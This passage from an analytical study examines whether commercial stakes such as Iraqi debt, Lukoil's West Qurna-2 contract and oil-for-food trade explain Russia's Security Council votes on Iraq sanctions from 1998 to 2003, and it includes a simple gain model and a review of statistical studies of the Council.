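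Yeltsin wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 30 December he told Clinton that "the main task now" was economic cooperation between their countries, according to the Clinton Library (1998) record. A White House spokesman quoted by RFE/RL said most of the conversation was not about Iraq. Russia had defaulted on part of its debt in August and badly needed foreign credit, so it could not risk a long break with the United States over Iraq.

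The bombing ended inspections, and the Council spent 1999 negotiating a replacement for UNSCOM. Russia, France and China opposed continuing the sanctions but wanted inspectors back in Iraq. The United States and Britain wanted tougher inspections, with sanctions remaining until Iraq cooperated. Resolution 1284 was closer to the Anglo-American position. It offered to suspend the sanctions, but Ross (2010), in *Testimony to the Chilcot Inquiry*, says this would take at least nine months, because the 120-day test of Iraqi cooperation could start only once a full monitoring system was in place. Carne Ross was the British diplomat who handled Iraq at the UN from 1997 to 2002 and helped negotiate the resolution.

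Russia abstained on Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999, along with France, China and Malaysia. Two weeks earlier it had abstained on a one-week extension of the oil-for-food programme. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's UN ambassador, thought the four abstentions gave Resolution 1284 "less political force". Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors, and could point out that three permanent members had not voted for the resolution.

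### The smart sanctions plan of 2001

When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, the sanctions were losing support. Many governments blamed them for the suffering of Iraqi civilians, and Iraq was selling more and more oil outside the UN programme. Bush's secretary of state, Colin Powell, wanted to narrow the sanctions to make them easier to defend.

The new plan would let Iraq import any civilian goods without the sanctions committee's permission, except those on a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses. In exchange, Iraq's neighbours would help to stop oil smuggling and bring the money under UN control. A British paper of March 2001 listed what the Iraq Inquiry calls the "implicit deals" in the plan. One would give France and Russia faster approval of contracts if they accepted continued UN control of Iraq's oil revenue.

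Britain put a draft before the Council in May, less than a month before the current phase of the oil-for-food programme was due to end. When it became clear that the talks would take longer, the United States proposed extending the programme by one month instead of the usual six to keep up the pressure. Russia objected at first but gave way after the United States released contracts that it had put on hold, many of them Russian, according to *Iraq sanctions reform* (2002) by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI), a British group. The UN's news service reported that the United States released 410 contracts worth $703.5 million across all supplying countries. That was almost a fifth of the $3.7 billion on hold at the end of May.

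The Council adopted the one-month extension unanimously on 1 June. In the same resolution it said it intended to adopt new arrangements for Iraqi trade by 4 July, so Russia had accepted the general aim. Iraq stopped exporting oil through the programme in protest.

Russia then asked for a public meeting, which the Council held on 26 June. According to the United Nations record, Sergei Lavrov, the Russian ambassador and later foreign minister, argued that the British draft would freeze the present situation instead of leading towards an end to sanctions. He said the list could block projects that Iraq's oil and energy industries needed. He also objected that the draft contained nothing on investment and could damage the legitimate trade of many countries, "including Russia".

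Investment was the issue that affected Lukoil most directly. The plan would have let a Russian company sell Iraq a pump but not invest in an Iraqi oil field. On 11 June France had proposed a draft, quoted by CASI, that would have let foreign companies invest in the Iraqi oil industry under arrangements approved by the Council. China also wanted investment allowed. If the Council had agreed, Lukoil might have been able to start work at West Qurna-2 with the sanctions still in force.

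### Russia's counterproposal

Russia circulated its own plan on the day of the public meeting. The Russian Federation's *Draft Resolution on Iraq* (2001) would have worked as follows:

- The heads of UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency would report when a reinforced system of weapons monitoring was fully in place, and the bans on civilian trade would then be suspended.
- During the suspension Iraq would still pay its oil revenue into the UN account, and governments would notify the sanctions committee of their contracts every 90 days.
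- Within 60 days of starting work in Iraq, the inspectors would draw up a precise list of the remaining disarmament tasks for the Council to approve.
- They would report on progress within 180 days after that, and the Council would then consider ending the sanctions altogether.

Under the Russian plan, if Iraq stopped cooperating, the Council would "consider whether to terminate the suspension". Ending the suspension would apparently have required a new decision, which Russia could have vetoed. The plan would therefore have been a much safer basis for a long investment than Resolution 1284, under which the suspension had to be renewed every 120 days.

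Paragraph 9 of Russia's draft repeated the demand in the 1991 ceasefire terms that Iraq repay its debts. The British draft was about imports and smuggling, and Russia did not need to raise debt in this dispute. Its draft offered a way to end the sanctions while protecting Russia's claim to repayment. It also conceded that the conditions for lifting the sanctions did not yet exist, as the United States and Britain had said for years.

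### The veto threat

In June the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to Powell that Russia saw the new scheme as "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests". According to the Jamestown Foundation, he also threatened in the letter to veto the scheme.

Meanwhile, the United States was winning over the other doubters. CASI reported that it released about $80 million of Chinese contracts, including $28 million for mobile telephone equipment from Huawei. The Pentagon had previously accused Huawei of helping Iraq upgrade its air defences. On 29 June the American representative announced that China and France had accepted the goods list. According to the Jamestown Foundation, British and American diplomats had fourteen of the Council's fifteen members behind the plan, and only Russia's veto stood in the way.

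They considered forcing a vote anyway, to show how isolated Russia was. James Cunningham, the US representative, said a veto "would bring our work to a halt" and hand Iraq a victory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Reform of Iraq Sanctions Regime* (2001). On 3 July the Council instead extended the existing programme unchanged for five months. Iraq resumed its oil exports a week later.

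### Sawers and Greenstock on Russia's motives

Two senior British officials later gave the Iraq Inquiry different explanations for Russia's refusal to agree to the plan to change the sanctions. John Sawers, who had been Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser, said the "real reason" was commercial. Senior Russians had told the British they were worried about their position in Iraq, and Saddam Hussein's government did not want the sanctions to change. He said the British understood that Iraq had "threatened to cut off all Russia's contracts" if Russia agreed to the plan, and that the Russians were "fairly open" about it.

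Greenstock told the inquiry that Russia would not accept new sanctions that lacked "stepping stones" out of them for Iraq. Russia considered the plan one-sided in that respect, whereas Resolution 1284 had at least been comprehensive. In his written statement, he said the Russians had no great objection to concentrating the sanctions on goods with military uses. But they wanted to end the sanctions altogether, and they believed that if they held out, international concern for Iraqi civilians would cause the whole system to collapse.

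Sawers and Greenstock were both describing Russian motives at second hand, more than eight years later. Sawers relied on what Russian officials said privately, and they were unlikely to invent a mercenary motive for themselves. However, he did not say how the British knew about the Iraqi threat. Greenstock negotiated with Russian diplomats in New York, who probably gave him their most respectable arguments. He also suspected a commercial motive at the time, and at the June meeting he warned Council members against letting "national economic self-interest" hold up help for the Iraqi people.

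The documents from 2001 support both accounts. Ivanov in his letter and Lavrov in his speech openly mentioned Russian trade, and the Russian draft contains the steps toward lifting sanctions that Greenstock remembered. The accounts also overlap, because a plan that offered no way to end sanctions would have kept Lukoil out of its field and left Iraq's debt to Russia unpaid.

Sawers's testimony explains more clearly than Greenstock's why Russian exporters had reason to fear the plan. It would have freed most civilian goods from American holds, and Russia had more than its share of held contracts. But Iraq chose its own suppliers and could punish Russian companies if Moscow voted for the plan.

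Iraq rewarded Russia soon afterwards. Its deputy oil minister promised new contracts "owing to Russia's positive role in foiling the 'smart sanctions' proposal", according to the Associated Press's *Iraq Promises Oil Contracts in Exchange* (2001). His ministry had previously criticised Russia for failing to carry out its contracts in the southern oil fields. Over the following six months, Russian companies signed more than $1.4 billion of deals under the oil-for-food programme, a third of their total since the programme began. By January 2002 Russia had passed Egypt and France to become Iraq's largest supplier, according to Lynch's *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (2002).

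Ross told the Iraq Inquiry that the veto threat also made Washington more suspicious of the Council. Russia had obstructed American officials even while they were trying to ease the sanctions, and this gave "ammunition" to those who thought the UN was useless for dealing with Iraq.

### Why Russia accepted the goods list in May 2002

In July 2001, British intelligence judged that Russia might not feel able to block another sanctions resolution, according to an assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry.

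Putin moved closer to the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 29 November the Council extended the oil-for-food programme by six months and decided that it would adopt a goods list on 30 May 2002, "subject to any refinements" agreed by its members. According to CASI, the wording was so ambiguous that two UN press statements on the same day interpreted it differently. Russia had accepted that there would be a list, though it could still argue over it.

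Most of the argument was between Russian and American officials. The Russians said their decisions were slow because so many ministries had a say, so the Americans went to Moscow to talk to those ministries directly. When the Russians came to Washington, they brought company representatives to meet the American technical experts. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, went through the objections with Ivanov and defeated them "point by point", according to Ross.

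The two governments reached agreement in Moscow on 28 March. A few days later, according to Choukri's *Iraq Puts Pressure On Russia* (2002), Aziz warned a Russian delegation that the plan would harm "not only the interests of Iraq but also those of Russia". In early May Russia asked for a short delay so that Putin could approve the text, but raised no new objections, according to Reuters' *Russia Delays UN* (2002).

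The Council adopted Resolution 1409 unanimously on 14 May, with Russia among its seven sponsors. Its members had dropped the most ambitious part of the original plan, the controls on smuggling. Wagner (2002), in *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, attributes this mainly to opposition from Iraq's neighbours, who profited from the trade. Dropping the controls also gave Iraq much less reason to fight the resolution, since Saddam Hussein's government could keep its income from smuggled oil. Iraq criticised the new rules but accepted them two days after the vote.

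The procedures made it harder to delay Russian exports. UN weapons experts would check each contract against the list. Only the listed items would go to the sanctions committee, and the rest of the shipment could go ahead. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) contains the full rules, under which an item counted as approved if the committee took no action within ten working days. A member could still object or ask for more information, but it could no longer place an indefinite hold on a whole civilian contract.

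The resolution did not contain the stepping stones that Greenstock said Russia had wanted. It did not change the conditions for ending sanctions set by Resolutions 687 and 1284, and it included no timetable or list of remaining tasks. It also did not allow foreign investment in Iraqi oil. If the lack of clear steps toward ending sanctions had been Russia's decisive objection in 2001, Russia should still have objected in 2002.

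That favours Sawers's explanation, although other circumstances had changed. The United States was now talking about removing Saddam Hussein by force. Alexander Pikayev, a military specialist in Moscow, thought Russia was making concessions on sanctions in the hope of postponing or preventing an attack. Dmitri Trenin, another Moscow analyst, thought Russia was preparing for a deal in which a new government in Baghdad would have to honour Iraq's obligations to Russia (both quoted in Baker 2002, *US and Russia*). Either aim would have made good relations with Washington more valuable than a year earlier.

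### How many contracts the United States released

In January 2002 the United States was blocking nearly $5 billion of contracts, about $900 million of them Russian. It released holds on Russian contracts before the vote, and American officials made clear that the releases were connected with the goods list. Lynch quotes a Council diplomat who said the Russians would be "rewarded by the Americans" if they accepted the list but would probably be "punished by the Iraqis".

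The published figures are:

- **9 January 2002:** The United States released a $147 million contract held by Technopromexport, a Russian builder of power stations. It promised to release another $60 million once it had received more paperwork. According to Lynch, a senior American official said that a dozen contracts worth over $200 million had been cleared.
- **Late March:** The United States lifted holds on over $200 million of Russian contracts, according to MERIP's *Sanctions Renewed on Iraq* (2002), by a research group on the Middle East.
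- **28 March:** The New York Times quoted Yuri Fedotov of the Russian Foreign Ministry as saying that the agreement "has the effect of freeing $740 million in Russian contracts". CASI preserves the quotation.
- **14 May:** Diplomats said Resolution 1409 could free more than $700 million of Russian goods, PBS (2002) reported.

The $200 million figures from January and March may refer to the same contracts. The larger figures seem to be what remained of the original $900 million. Subtracting the $147 million contract leaves $753 million, and subtracting the promised $60 million as well leaves $693 million. Fedotov was therefore probably counting almost every Russian contract still on hold.

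It is harder to tell how much of the $740 million Russia received. A diplomat told the Financial Times in early April that the United States had made its "boldest move yet" to win agreement with the holds, which suggests that it had already decided to release them. But the UN's totals for contracts on hold did not fall much. The UN reported that contracts worth $5.1 billion were on hold in April, and that in one week the committee released $43 million and put $76 million of new contracts on hold. In August the backlog was still $5.08 billion, and the UN reported that experts using the new procedures had cleared only about $40 million of it since mid-July.

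Russia seems to have secured around $200 million before the vote and the prospect of about $700 million more. American officials had told Moscow that its contracts would move faster if it endorsed the list. That makes it hard to believe John Wolf, the chief American negotiator, who insisted that the holds were "apolitical" and existed only to prevent military exports.

Richard Wilson, then head of the civil service, told the Iraq Inquiry that Blair was disappointed by the concessions to Russia and saw them as a significant weakness. Straw later wrote that Resolution 1409 could not plug the "gaping holes" in the sanctions and that its failure marked the end of containment. Ross disagreed, testifying that the sanctions still prevented Iraq from rearming on any large scale and that Britain and the United States could have done much more against smuggling under the existing resolutions.

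### Competing promises in 2002

Iraq responded with larger promises. In August 2002 its ambassador in Moscow, Abbas Khalaf, announced that Iraq and Russia would soon sign a cooperation programme worth about $40 billion, covering oil, electricity, railways, irrigation and other projects. Lynch had reported in January that they were discussing about $30 billion of future work, so negotiations were well under way before the summer's talk of war.

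The $40 billion was a target for contracts that companies might sign, and Russia's profit would be far smaller. Much of the work, especially new investment in oil fields, depended on the end of sanctions. The two governments do not appear to have signed the programme before the war. Still, Moscow could see from the announcement what it might lose if the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein.

American officials tried to reduce that fear. Before Bush visited Russia in May, analysts discussed what he might offer Putin in return for help over Iraq. John Tedstrom of the East West Institute in New York doubted that the United States would guarantee Iraq's debt to Russia and thought it more likely to promise help with Russia's own debts to the West, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sounding Out Russia on Hussein*.

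In November Bush told Russian television that the United States knew Russia had economic interests in Iraq and would respect them. He did not say which interests or how. The United States could not easily have promised more without admitting that it intended to choose Iraq's next government, and a written guarantee for Lukoil would have angered American oil companies that wanted the same fields. Russia had no way to enforce a general assurance, as it learned the following April, when American officials began urging it to forgive Iraq's debt.

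### The vote for Resolution 1441

On 12 September 2002 Bush asked the UN General Assembly to make Iraq comply with the Council's resolutions. Iraq soon said it would let inspectors return. The United States and Britain wanted a new resolution with tougher conditions, backed by the threat of force, before the inspectors went in.

Russia and France spent the next eight weeks trying to stop the United States from treating the resolution as permission to invade. The adopted text gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it failed. It required the Council to meet to consider any Iraqi breach, but did not state that a second resolution was necessary before an attack. All fifteen members, including Russia, voted for it on 8 November. Russia, France and China then said in a joint statement that the resolution did not authorise the automatic use of force.

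Resolution 1441 offered no sanctions relief and set no new date for considering it. Its timetable was also much faster than that of Resolution 1284. Ross points out that the inspectors had to update the Council 60 days after starting work, while the earlier resolution had allowed at least nine months before any judgement on Iraqi disarmament. Russia accepted these terms because the alternative was probably an American attack with no inspections and no further Council meeting, and a veto would not have protected Iraq or Lukoil's contract.

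### Iraq cancels Lukoil's contract

About a month after the vote, Iraq's oil ministry told Lukoil that it had cancelled the West Qurna-2 agreement. The news became public on 12 December 2002. The ministry said Lukoil had failed to do the promised work, which Lukoil blamed on the sanctions. Lukoil denied that Iraq could cancel the contract on its own and said it would seek arbitration in Geneva.

However, the ministry had complained about Lukoil's lack of progress before without cancelling anything, so the timing suggests that something else had changed.

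Iraq may have been punishing Russia for Resolution 1441, as it had reportedly threatened to do over smart sanctions. Or it may have been punishing Lukoil, which had been seeking assurances during the autumn that a future Iraqi government would honour its contract. Saddam Hussein is unlikely to have been pleased that Lukoil was preparing for his overthrow.

Iraq's next steps fit the second explanation better. In January 2003 it signed new agreements with other Russian companies, including Stroitransgaz and Soyuzneftegaz, rather than cutting off Russian business in general. It may also have hoped that the cancellation would push Moscow to do more to stop the war, with the field available again as a reward.

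The Russian government protested about the cancellation but did not turn against Iraq. On 30 December the Council adopted Resolution 1454, which added goods to the review list. Russia and Syria abstained. Russia could have retaliated over Lukoil by voting for the tighter controls.

### From the war to Resolution 1483

In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution that would clear the way for war. On 5 March the foreign ministers of Russia, France and Germany declared that they would not allow the Council to authorise force. The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. The United States had dropped the smart sanctions plan in 2001 rather than face a Russian veto, but in 2003 it went ahead without the Council because it already had the means to overthrow Saddam Hussein and believed earlier resolutions gave it enough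 legal authority.

After Saddam Hussein's fall, the United States and Russia switched positions on the sanctions. The United States wanted them lifted immediately, while Putin, who had spent years seeking relief for Iraq, now insisted on the disarmament conditions. At a press conference with Blair in late April, he said that the sanctions could end only when there was no suspicion that Iraq possessed banned weapons, and that this should be "subject to a Security Council vote". He joked that Saddam might be sitting in a bunker on a case of them, according to MEED's *UK and Russia display divisions over Iraq*.

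Putin's position had a legal argument behind it, since the Council had never certified that Iraq had disarmed. Russia also had a more immediate interest in delay. A British government paper summarised by the Iraq Inquiry found that France and Russia wanted to protect their companies' existing contracts under the oil-for-food programme. Those contracts were at risk because the new authorities in Baghdad had no reason to keep buying from suppliers that Saddam Hussein had chosen.

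On 22 May Russia voted for Resolution 1483, which lifted all the sanctions except the arms ban. The vote was fourteen to none, and Syria did not take part. *New Master of Iraqi Oil Ceremonies* (Fitz and Keliher, 2003) says that Powell had won over the doubters with many telephone calls and "minor concessions".

The Council made one concession that mattered to Russian exporters. It gave the oil-for-food programme six months to close, during which the UN would review the contracts it had already approved and funded, and give priority to those that were still useful. But the resolution did not mention Lukoil's 1997 West Qurna-2 contract, and left a future Iraqi government to decide whether it was still valid.

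## How far the stakes explain Russia's votes

If Russia voted to protect Lukoil's contract and collect Iraq's debt, its opposition to the sanctions should have grown as it had more money at risk, but its record does not fit that prediction. Its opposition should also have shifted when Iraq or the United States made threats or offers, and the record fits this fairly well. Finally, its opposition should have weakened if another power guaranteed its claims, but this was never properly tested because the United States refused to give any guarantees.

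### Money at risk

The timing of Russia's early positions roughly matches its economic stakes in Iraq. Yeltsin was already asking for sanctions relief in January 1994, when the debt was Russia's main claim on Iraq. Russia began abstaining on Iraq resolutions in September 1997, six months after Lukoil signed the West Qurna-2 contract, and threatened a veto in 2001, when its trade under the oil-for-food programme was growing quickly. But Primakov, who had long ties to Baghdad, had become foreign minister in 1996, and under him Russia might have abstained in 1997 even without the oil contract.

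Iraq's cancellation of the contract in December 2002 is a better test of whether the stakes explain Russia's votes, because it suddenly removed one of Russia's largest claims. Reuters quoted a Russian government source as saying that Moscow now had less reason to oppose an American-led war. Yet Russia's opposition hardened after the cancellation. It abstained on tighter import controls less than three weeks later, and in March 2003 it promised to vote against the resolution clearing the way for war.

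Russia's position in 2003 is weak evidence for or against the contract's influence. Russia could still have had a creditor's motive, since the debt was outstanding and Iraq might have given the field back as a reward, but a war also threatened things that Russia valued for other reasons.

### Threats and offers

The dispute over smart sanctions is the best evidence for the commercial explanation. Russia blocked the plan in 2001 after Iraq had reportedly threatened its contracts, and accepted a narrower version in 2002 as the United States released Russian goods. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russian lawmakers and representatives of major oil companies also made an appeal citing the same financial worries that Ivanov had raised with Powell.

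Lavrov gave the Council other reasons for opposing the British draft. He argued that it would tighten the economic restrictions and that imposing it without Baghdad's consent was "utterly unrealistic", according to UN News' *Security Council holds open debate on oil-for-food programme for Iraq*. The argument about consent was convenient for Russian exporters, since Iraq could punish them if Russia ignored its wishes. It was also reasonable, because the plan needed Iraq to keep selling oil through the UN.

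Iraqi threats did not always work. Russia voted for Resolution 1441 in November 2002, and Dawn's *Russia’s vote at UN cost Iraq oil deal* reports that Lukoil blamed this vote for the loss of its contract. According to the British intelligence assessment of September 2002, published by the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq had also pressed Russia to trade illegally, but the Russian government had resisted. Iraq's power to pressure Russia was limited because Iraq needed a supporter on the Council more than Russia needed any one Iraqi contract.

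### The missing guarantee

In October 2002, analysts in Moscow thought Russia was using its Security Council seat to win a promise from Washington about Russian commercial interests. One of them, Stephen O'Sullivan of the brokerage United Financial Group, predicted that Russia would "at best" abstain on the new Iraq resolution, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. Russia voted for the resolution a few weeks later without receiving the promise.

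American officials had said they would not "sign blank checks". *Russia and the War in Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service report (Goldman 2003), gives their reasons. Iraq owed money to many countries, so they did not think Russia's debt belonged in a special category. American oil companies had also been shut out of Iraq, and the officials saw no reason to reserve fields for Russian competitors. Russia also wanted reassurance about the oil price, which the United States said it did not control. American officials reportedly suggested a "gentleman's agreement" instead, but Russia wanted something firmer.

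In late February 2003 Putin sent Voloshin, his chief of staff, to Washington, and the Russian press reported that he was trying to trade Russia's support or abstention for economic deals. He seems to have come home without a guarantee. On 10 March Ivanov said that Russia would vote against the war resolution. Goldman lists several reasons for the harder line and suggests that the lack of firm assurances was perhaps the most important.

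The creditor explanation predicts that sequence, but Russia might have opposed the war even with a guarantee. Russia's vote in May to lift the sanctions does not settle whether the explanation is correct. IslamOnline's *Russia 'sold' UN Iraq vote for oil & debt* (2003) quotes the newspaper Izvestia's claim that Russia had exchanged its vote for respect for its contracts and the debt Iraq owed it. If so, Russia got little in return, because Resolution 1483 protected Iraq's oil revenue from creditors and left Lukoil's contract to a future Iraqi government.

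### A model of Russia's gain

A simple model shows how much the claims could have been worth to Russia when it decided whether to oppose the sanctions:

G = q × (rD + C − T) − P

Here G is Russia's gain from opposing the sanctions, and q is how much its opposition raises the chance that the Council lifts them with Saddam Hussein still in power. D is the debt, r is the share of it that Russia expects to recover, and C is the present value of the West Qurna-2 contract once sanctions end. T is the present value of the special trade that Russia would lose only if the sanctions ended, so it belongs inside the brackets. P is what Russia loses through penalties from other powers and offers it forgoes by refusing to cooperate.

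The table gives one set of values unfavourable to opposition and one favourable to it:

| Input | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| q, added chance of lifting | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| D, debt | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| r, share recovered | 7% | 35% |
| C, contract | $0.58 billion | $1.54 billion |
| T, lost trade | $1.90 billion | $0.47 billion |
| P, penalties and forgone offers | $148 million | $37 million |
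| **G, gain from opposing** | **−$156 million** | **+$350 million** |

The lower recovery rate is what Russia eventually got, and the higher one is what it would have got if the Paris Club had cancelled nothing beyond the discount that Russia appears to have accepted in 1997. The contract values come from the earlier illustration of $1 profit a barrel. The lower value assumes five years to first oil and an even chance that the contract is cancelled, while the higher one assumes two years and no cancellation. The two-year wait is close to what Lukoil was promising. According to Global Policy Forum's article, Lukoil's vice president, Leonid Fedun, said the company could extract up to 30 million tons within three years of the end of sanctions. If he meant 30 million tons a year, that is the full planned output of 600,000 barrels a day.

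The lost trade in the table is five years of profit at an assumed margin of either 5 or 20 per cent. The annual revenue is assumed to be $2.5 billion, the British estimate of what Russia would earn from oil-for-food contracts in 2002. The same two margins are used for the $740 million of Russian contracts that the United States was offering to release. Future money is again discounted at 10 per cent a year.

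In the favourable column, Russia comes out ahead if q, the amount by which its opposition raises the chance of lifting, exceeds about 1 percentage point. Changing any one of the other inputs to its unfavourable value still leaves Russia at least $90 million ahead, even if the higher profit margin applies to both the lost trade and the held contracts. In the unfavourable column, no value of q puts Russia ahead, because ending the sanctions would cost it more in trade than it gained from its claims.

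Goldman puts the possible value of Russian oil contracts in Iraq at up to $30 billion over 20 years. If all of that were profit, which is unlikely, the favourable value of C would rise to about $10.5 billion. Russia would then break even at 0.3 percentage points, but it would still have to believe its opposition could sway the United States and Britain.

P could also be much larger than the table allows. In mid-2004 Russia owed Paris Club governments $40.9 billion. If opposing the United States over Iraq had led to worse terms on a similar debt, costing Russia 1 per cent of the sum owed, it would have lost about $409 million, enough to make even the favourable result negative.

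### What the model leaves out in 2001

The hope of lifting sanctions is a weak explanation for Russia's threat to veto smart sanctions. Iraq's threat to withdraw contracts explains it better, since losing them would have hurt Russia even if the sanctions were never lifted.

By mid-2001 Russian companies had signed about $2.8 billion of supply contracts in four and a half years, or roughly $600 million a year. In January 2002 about $900 million of Russian contracts were on hold. If held and future contracts earned the same profit margin, losing the Iraqi market would have cost Russia more than it gained from the release of every held contract, provided the market would otherwise have lasted at least eighteen months.

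Actual shipments were much smaller. Wallander (2002), in *Russia's Interest in Trading with the "Axis of Evil"*, puts Russian exports to Iraq at $187 million in 2001, out of total exports of $101.6 billion. At that rate, the held contracts were worth almost five years of trade. The veto threat made commercial sense mainly if Russia expected to win more contracts, and Iraq did award it many more in the following months.

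By the spring of 2002, US officials were talking openly about overthrowing Saddam Hussein. The Iraqi market might disappear within a year, so protecting it mattered less to Russia relative to the $900 million on hold. This may partly explain why Russia accepted the goods list despite a similar Iraqi warning.

### The price of oil

A full return of Iraqi oil could lower the price of Russia's own exports, as Clinton had warned Yeltsin in 1994. In 2000 those exports earned $25.3 billion, according to Goldman, while the federal budget was $48 billion. At about $25 a barrel, each $1 fall in the price would have cost Russia about $1 billion a year, slightly more than in 1994.

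Wallander cites a broader estimate from the Moscow brokerage Troika Dialog that a $1 change in the oil price moved Russian GDP by 0.35 per cent. Russia's economy was worth about $300 billion in 2001, so this also comes to roughly $1 billion.

At that rate, a fall of 22 cents a barrel would cost Russia $219 million a year, the amount West Qurna-2's partners might earn in the earlier illustration. A $1 fall lasting five years would cost about $3.8 billion in present value, almost cancelling the $3.87 billion inside the brackets in the favourable column. Opposing the sanctions would then pay only if it raised the chance of lifting them by more than about 50 percentage points.

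Lifting the sanctions would not have immediately caused a large rise in oil supply. The Council had already removed the limit on Iraqi oil sales, so a large increase had to come from repairs and new fields, which take years. Other exporters might also have cut their output to support the price. But Lukoil's own project would have added to Iraqi production, so its success would have helped Lukoil's business in Iraq while hurting Russian oil exports, including Lukoil's.

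Russians who feared a fall in oil prices mostly expected it to follow an American victory. Aleksei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the Duma's defence committee, said that if a pro-American government in Baghdad sold oil without limits, "our budget will collapse" (Global Policy Forum). Mikhail Khodorkovsky, head of the oil company Yukos, worried that American firms would develop Iraq's oil fields so thoroughly that prices would drop. Wallander reports that Russian oil companies would stop making a profit at $11 to $13 a barrel. Concern about the oil price therefore gave Russia a reason to oppose the war, but also a reason not to mind very much if its campaign against the sanctions failed.

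### What Iraq believed it was buying

Saddam Hussein does not seem to have expected Russia to get the sanctions lifted. According to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, which draws on captured Iraqi records and interviews with former officials, he at first thought the sanctions would be short-lived. He had given up that belief by 1998, when the Council was still keeping the sanctions in force even though he considered the resolutions fulfilled. In a speech in January 2000, he said the embargo "will corrode by itself" rather than end through a Council resolution.

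If Saddam Hussein meant what he said, he thought q was close to zero and was paying for something else. The Iraq Survey Group found that he wanted, at a minimum, to divide the five permanent members and turn international opinion against the sanctions, so that they would become a "paper tiger" even if the United States insisted on keeping them. A divided Council was also less likely to police Iraq's government-to-government trade deals with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt, which brought in more than $7.5 billion outside UN control.

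Russia was useful to Iraq even when it lost a vote or abstained, because it could still argue for Iraqi contracts, complain about American holds and resist tighter enforcement. Iraq paid partly with underpriced oil, which cost it little, so it did not need much in return.

Saddam Hussein gave the January 2000 speech on the anniversary of the Iraqi armed forces, an occasion that called for confidence, and he may have been making the best of a bad position. He also had not completely given up on a formal end to the sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group thought he let the inspectors return in September 2002 partly because he calculated that a burst of cooperation might end the sanctions.

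### Power, war and domestic politics

The strongest alternative to the commercial explanation is that Russia wanted to restrain the United States. The Security Council was one of the few places where a weakened Russia still had the same formal power as the United States, and every American attack without the Council's approval made that power less useful. Goldman describes a widespread wish in Russia for a "multi-polar" world and a sense that Iraq was an old friend whom Russia should not betray.

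Wallander doubted that Russia was trying to compete with the United States. If it were, she argued, it could have made trouble over matters far more important than Iraqi oil contracts. Instead it had largely gone along with NATO enlargement, American missile defence and American bases in Central Asia. She thought Russia dealt with Iraq because the Russian economy was weak. Iraq bought Volga cars and grain harvesters that Russian factories could hardly sell anywhere else.

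Her argument is stronger against the idea that Russia had a general policy of opposing the United States than against the idea that it specifically disliked American wars. A policy memo from PONARS, a network of scholars studying Russia, attributes Russia's wish to ease the sanctions mainly to economic interests, but its opposition to unilateral American force to concern for the UN and the Council's authority. That account fits Russia's strong protests against both the December 1998 bombing and the 2003 invasion. Russia protested in 2003 even though it had much less at stake financially than a year earlier.

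Russian voters and politicians pushed the government in the same direction as the commercial stakes. More than 90 per cent of Russians opposed the war, according to Goldman, and Putin faced a parliamentary election in December 2003 and a presidential one the following March. In the sanctions disputes, domestic politics is harder to separate from the commercial stakes, because some of the politicians who campaigned against the sanctions had received Iraqi oil allocations. They may have wanted the sanctions lifted anyway, but they were not independent.

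In 2001 Putin decided that Russia's recovery depended on trade, investment and cooperation with the West, which gave Russia a reason to preserve good relations with Washington. This helps explain why Russia accepted the goods list in May 2002 and Resolution 1441 that November, despite Iraqi pressure. It explains Russia's position in March 2003 less well. The American ambassador, Alexander Vershbow, reportedly warned that a veto would damage cooperation on security, energy, missile defence and space, but Russia did not withdraw its promise to vote against the war. France and Germany took the same position, so Russia risked less by defying Washington than it would have alone.

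The commercial stakes explain much of what Russia asked for, since it had no strategic reason to put debt repayment into its 2001 draft resolution or to bargain over individual export contracts. The stakes are a weaker explanation of when Russia was prepared to oppose the United States outright. Its relationship with Washington and its attitude to American military force seem to have mattered more in those decisions.

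British intelligence thought Moscow saw the return of inspectors as the best way to avoid a war and get the sanctions lifted, and that Iraq's refusal to readmit them was beginning to irritate Moscow. Russia could therefore have voted for Resolution 1441 even if it cared only about money, so the vote alone cannot show whether money was its main motive.

### Statistical studies of the Council

Researchers have looked for a general link between permanent members' economic ties and the Council's decisions, mostly decisions about where to send peacekeepers, and their results are mixed.

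University of Colorado Boulder's *When does U.N. give peace a chance?* (2015) describes a study by Symon Stojek and Jaroslav Tir, which found that countries in civil war were 20 per cent more likely to receive peacekeepers if they had strong trade ties with Germany, Japan and the permanent members of the Security Council. On this view, powerful states pay to restore order where they expect to do business.

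Marbach (2021), in *Analyzing decision records from committees*, found the opposite. The study covers 102 civil conflicts, 17 of which received a UN operation, and counts each year of each conflict separately, giving 885 cases. Most of these cases never came to a vote, so Marbach used a statistical model, based on the Council's voting rule and decisions, to infer how likely each of its fifteen members was to support an operation.

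More trade with the country in conflict made a member less likely to support an operation. The estimated coefficient for a large increase in trade, of two standard deviations, was −1.09, which would lower an even chance of support to about 14 per cent. Marbach put the probability that the effect was negative at 95 per cent, although the 95 per cent interval, from −2.61 to 0.15, just included zero.

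Using Russian trade alone gave a larger negative coefficient, −2.09. Marbach calls that version of the model misspecified and warns that it does not measure how trade affected Russia's own votes, so it is a poor guide to Russia's votes on Iraq. Stojek and Tir's sample may explain most of the difference between their result and Marbach's. Marbach says that conflicts directly involving permanent members, such as the one in Northern Ireland, drove much of their positive result.

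Other work suggests that trade is only part of the explanation. In *UN interventions*, Duque, Jetter and Sosa (2014) found that each additional 1,000 kilometres from the United States, Britain and France reduced the probability of a UN military intervention by 4 per cent, and that trade relationships did not account for this. They found no such pattern for non-military interventions.

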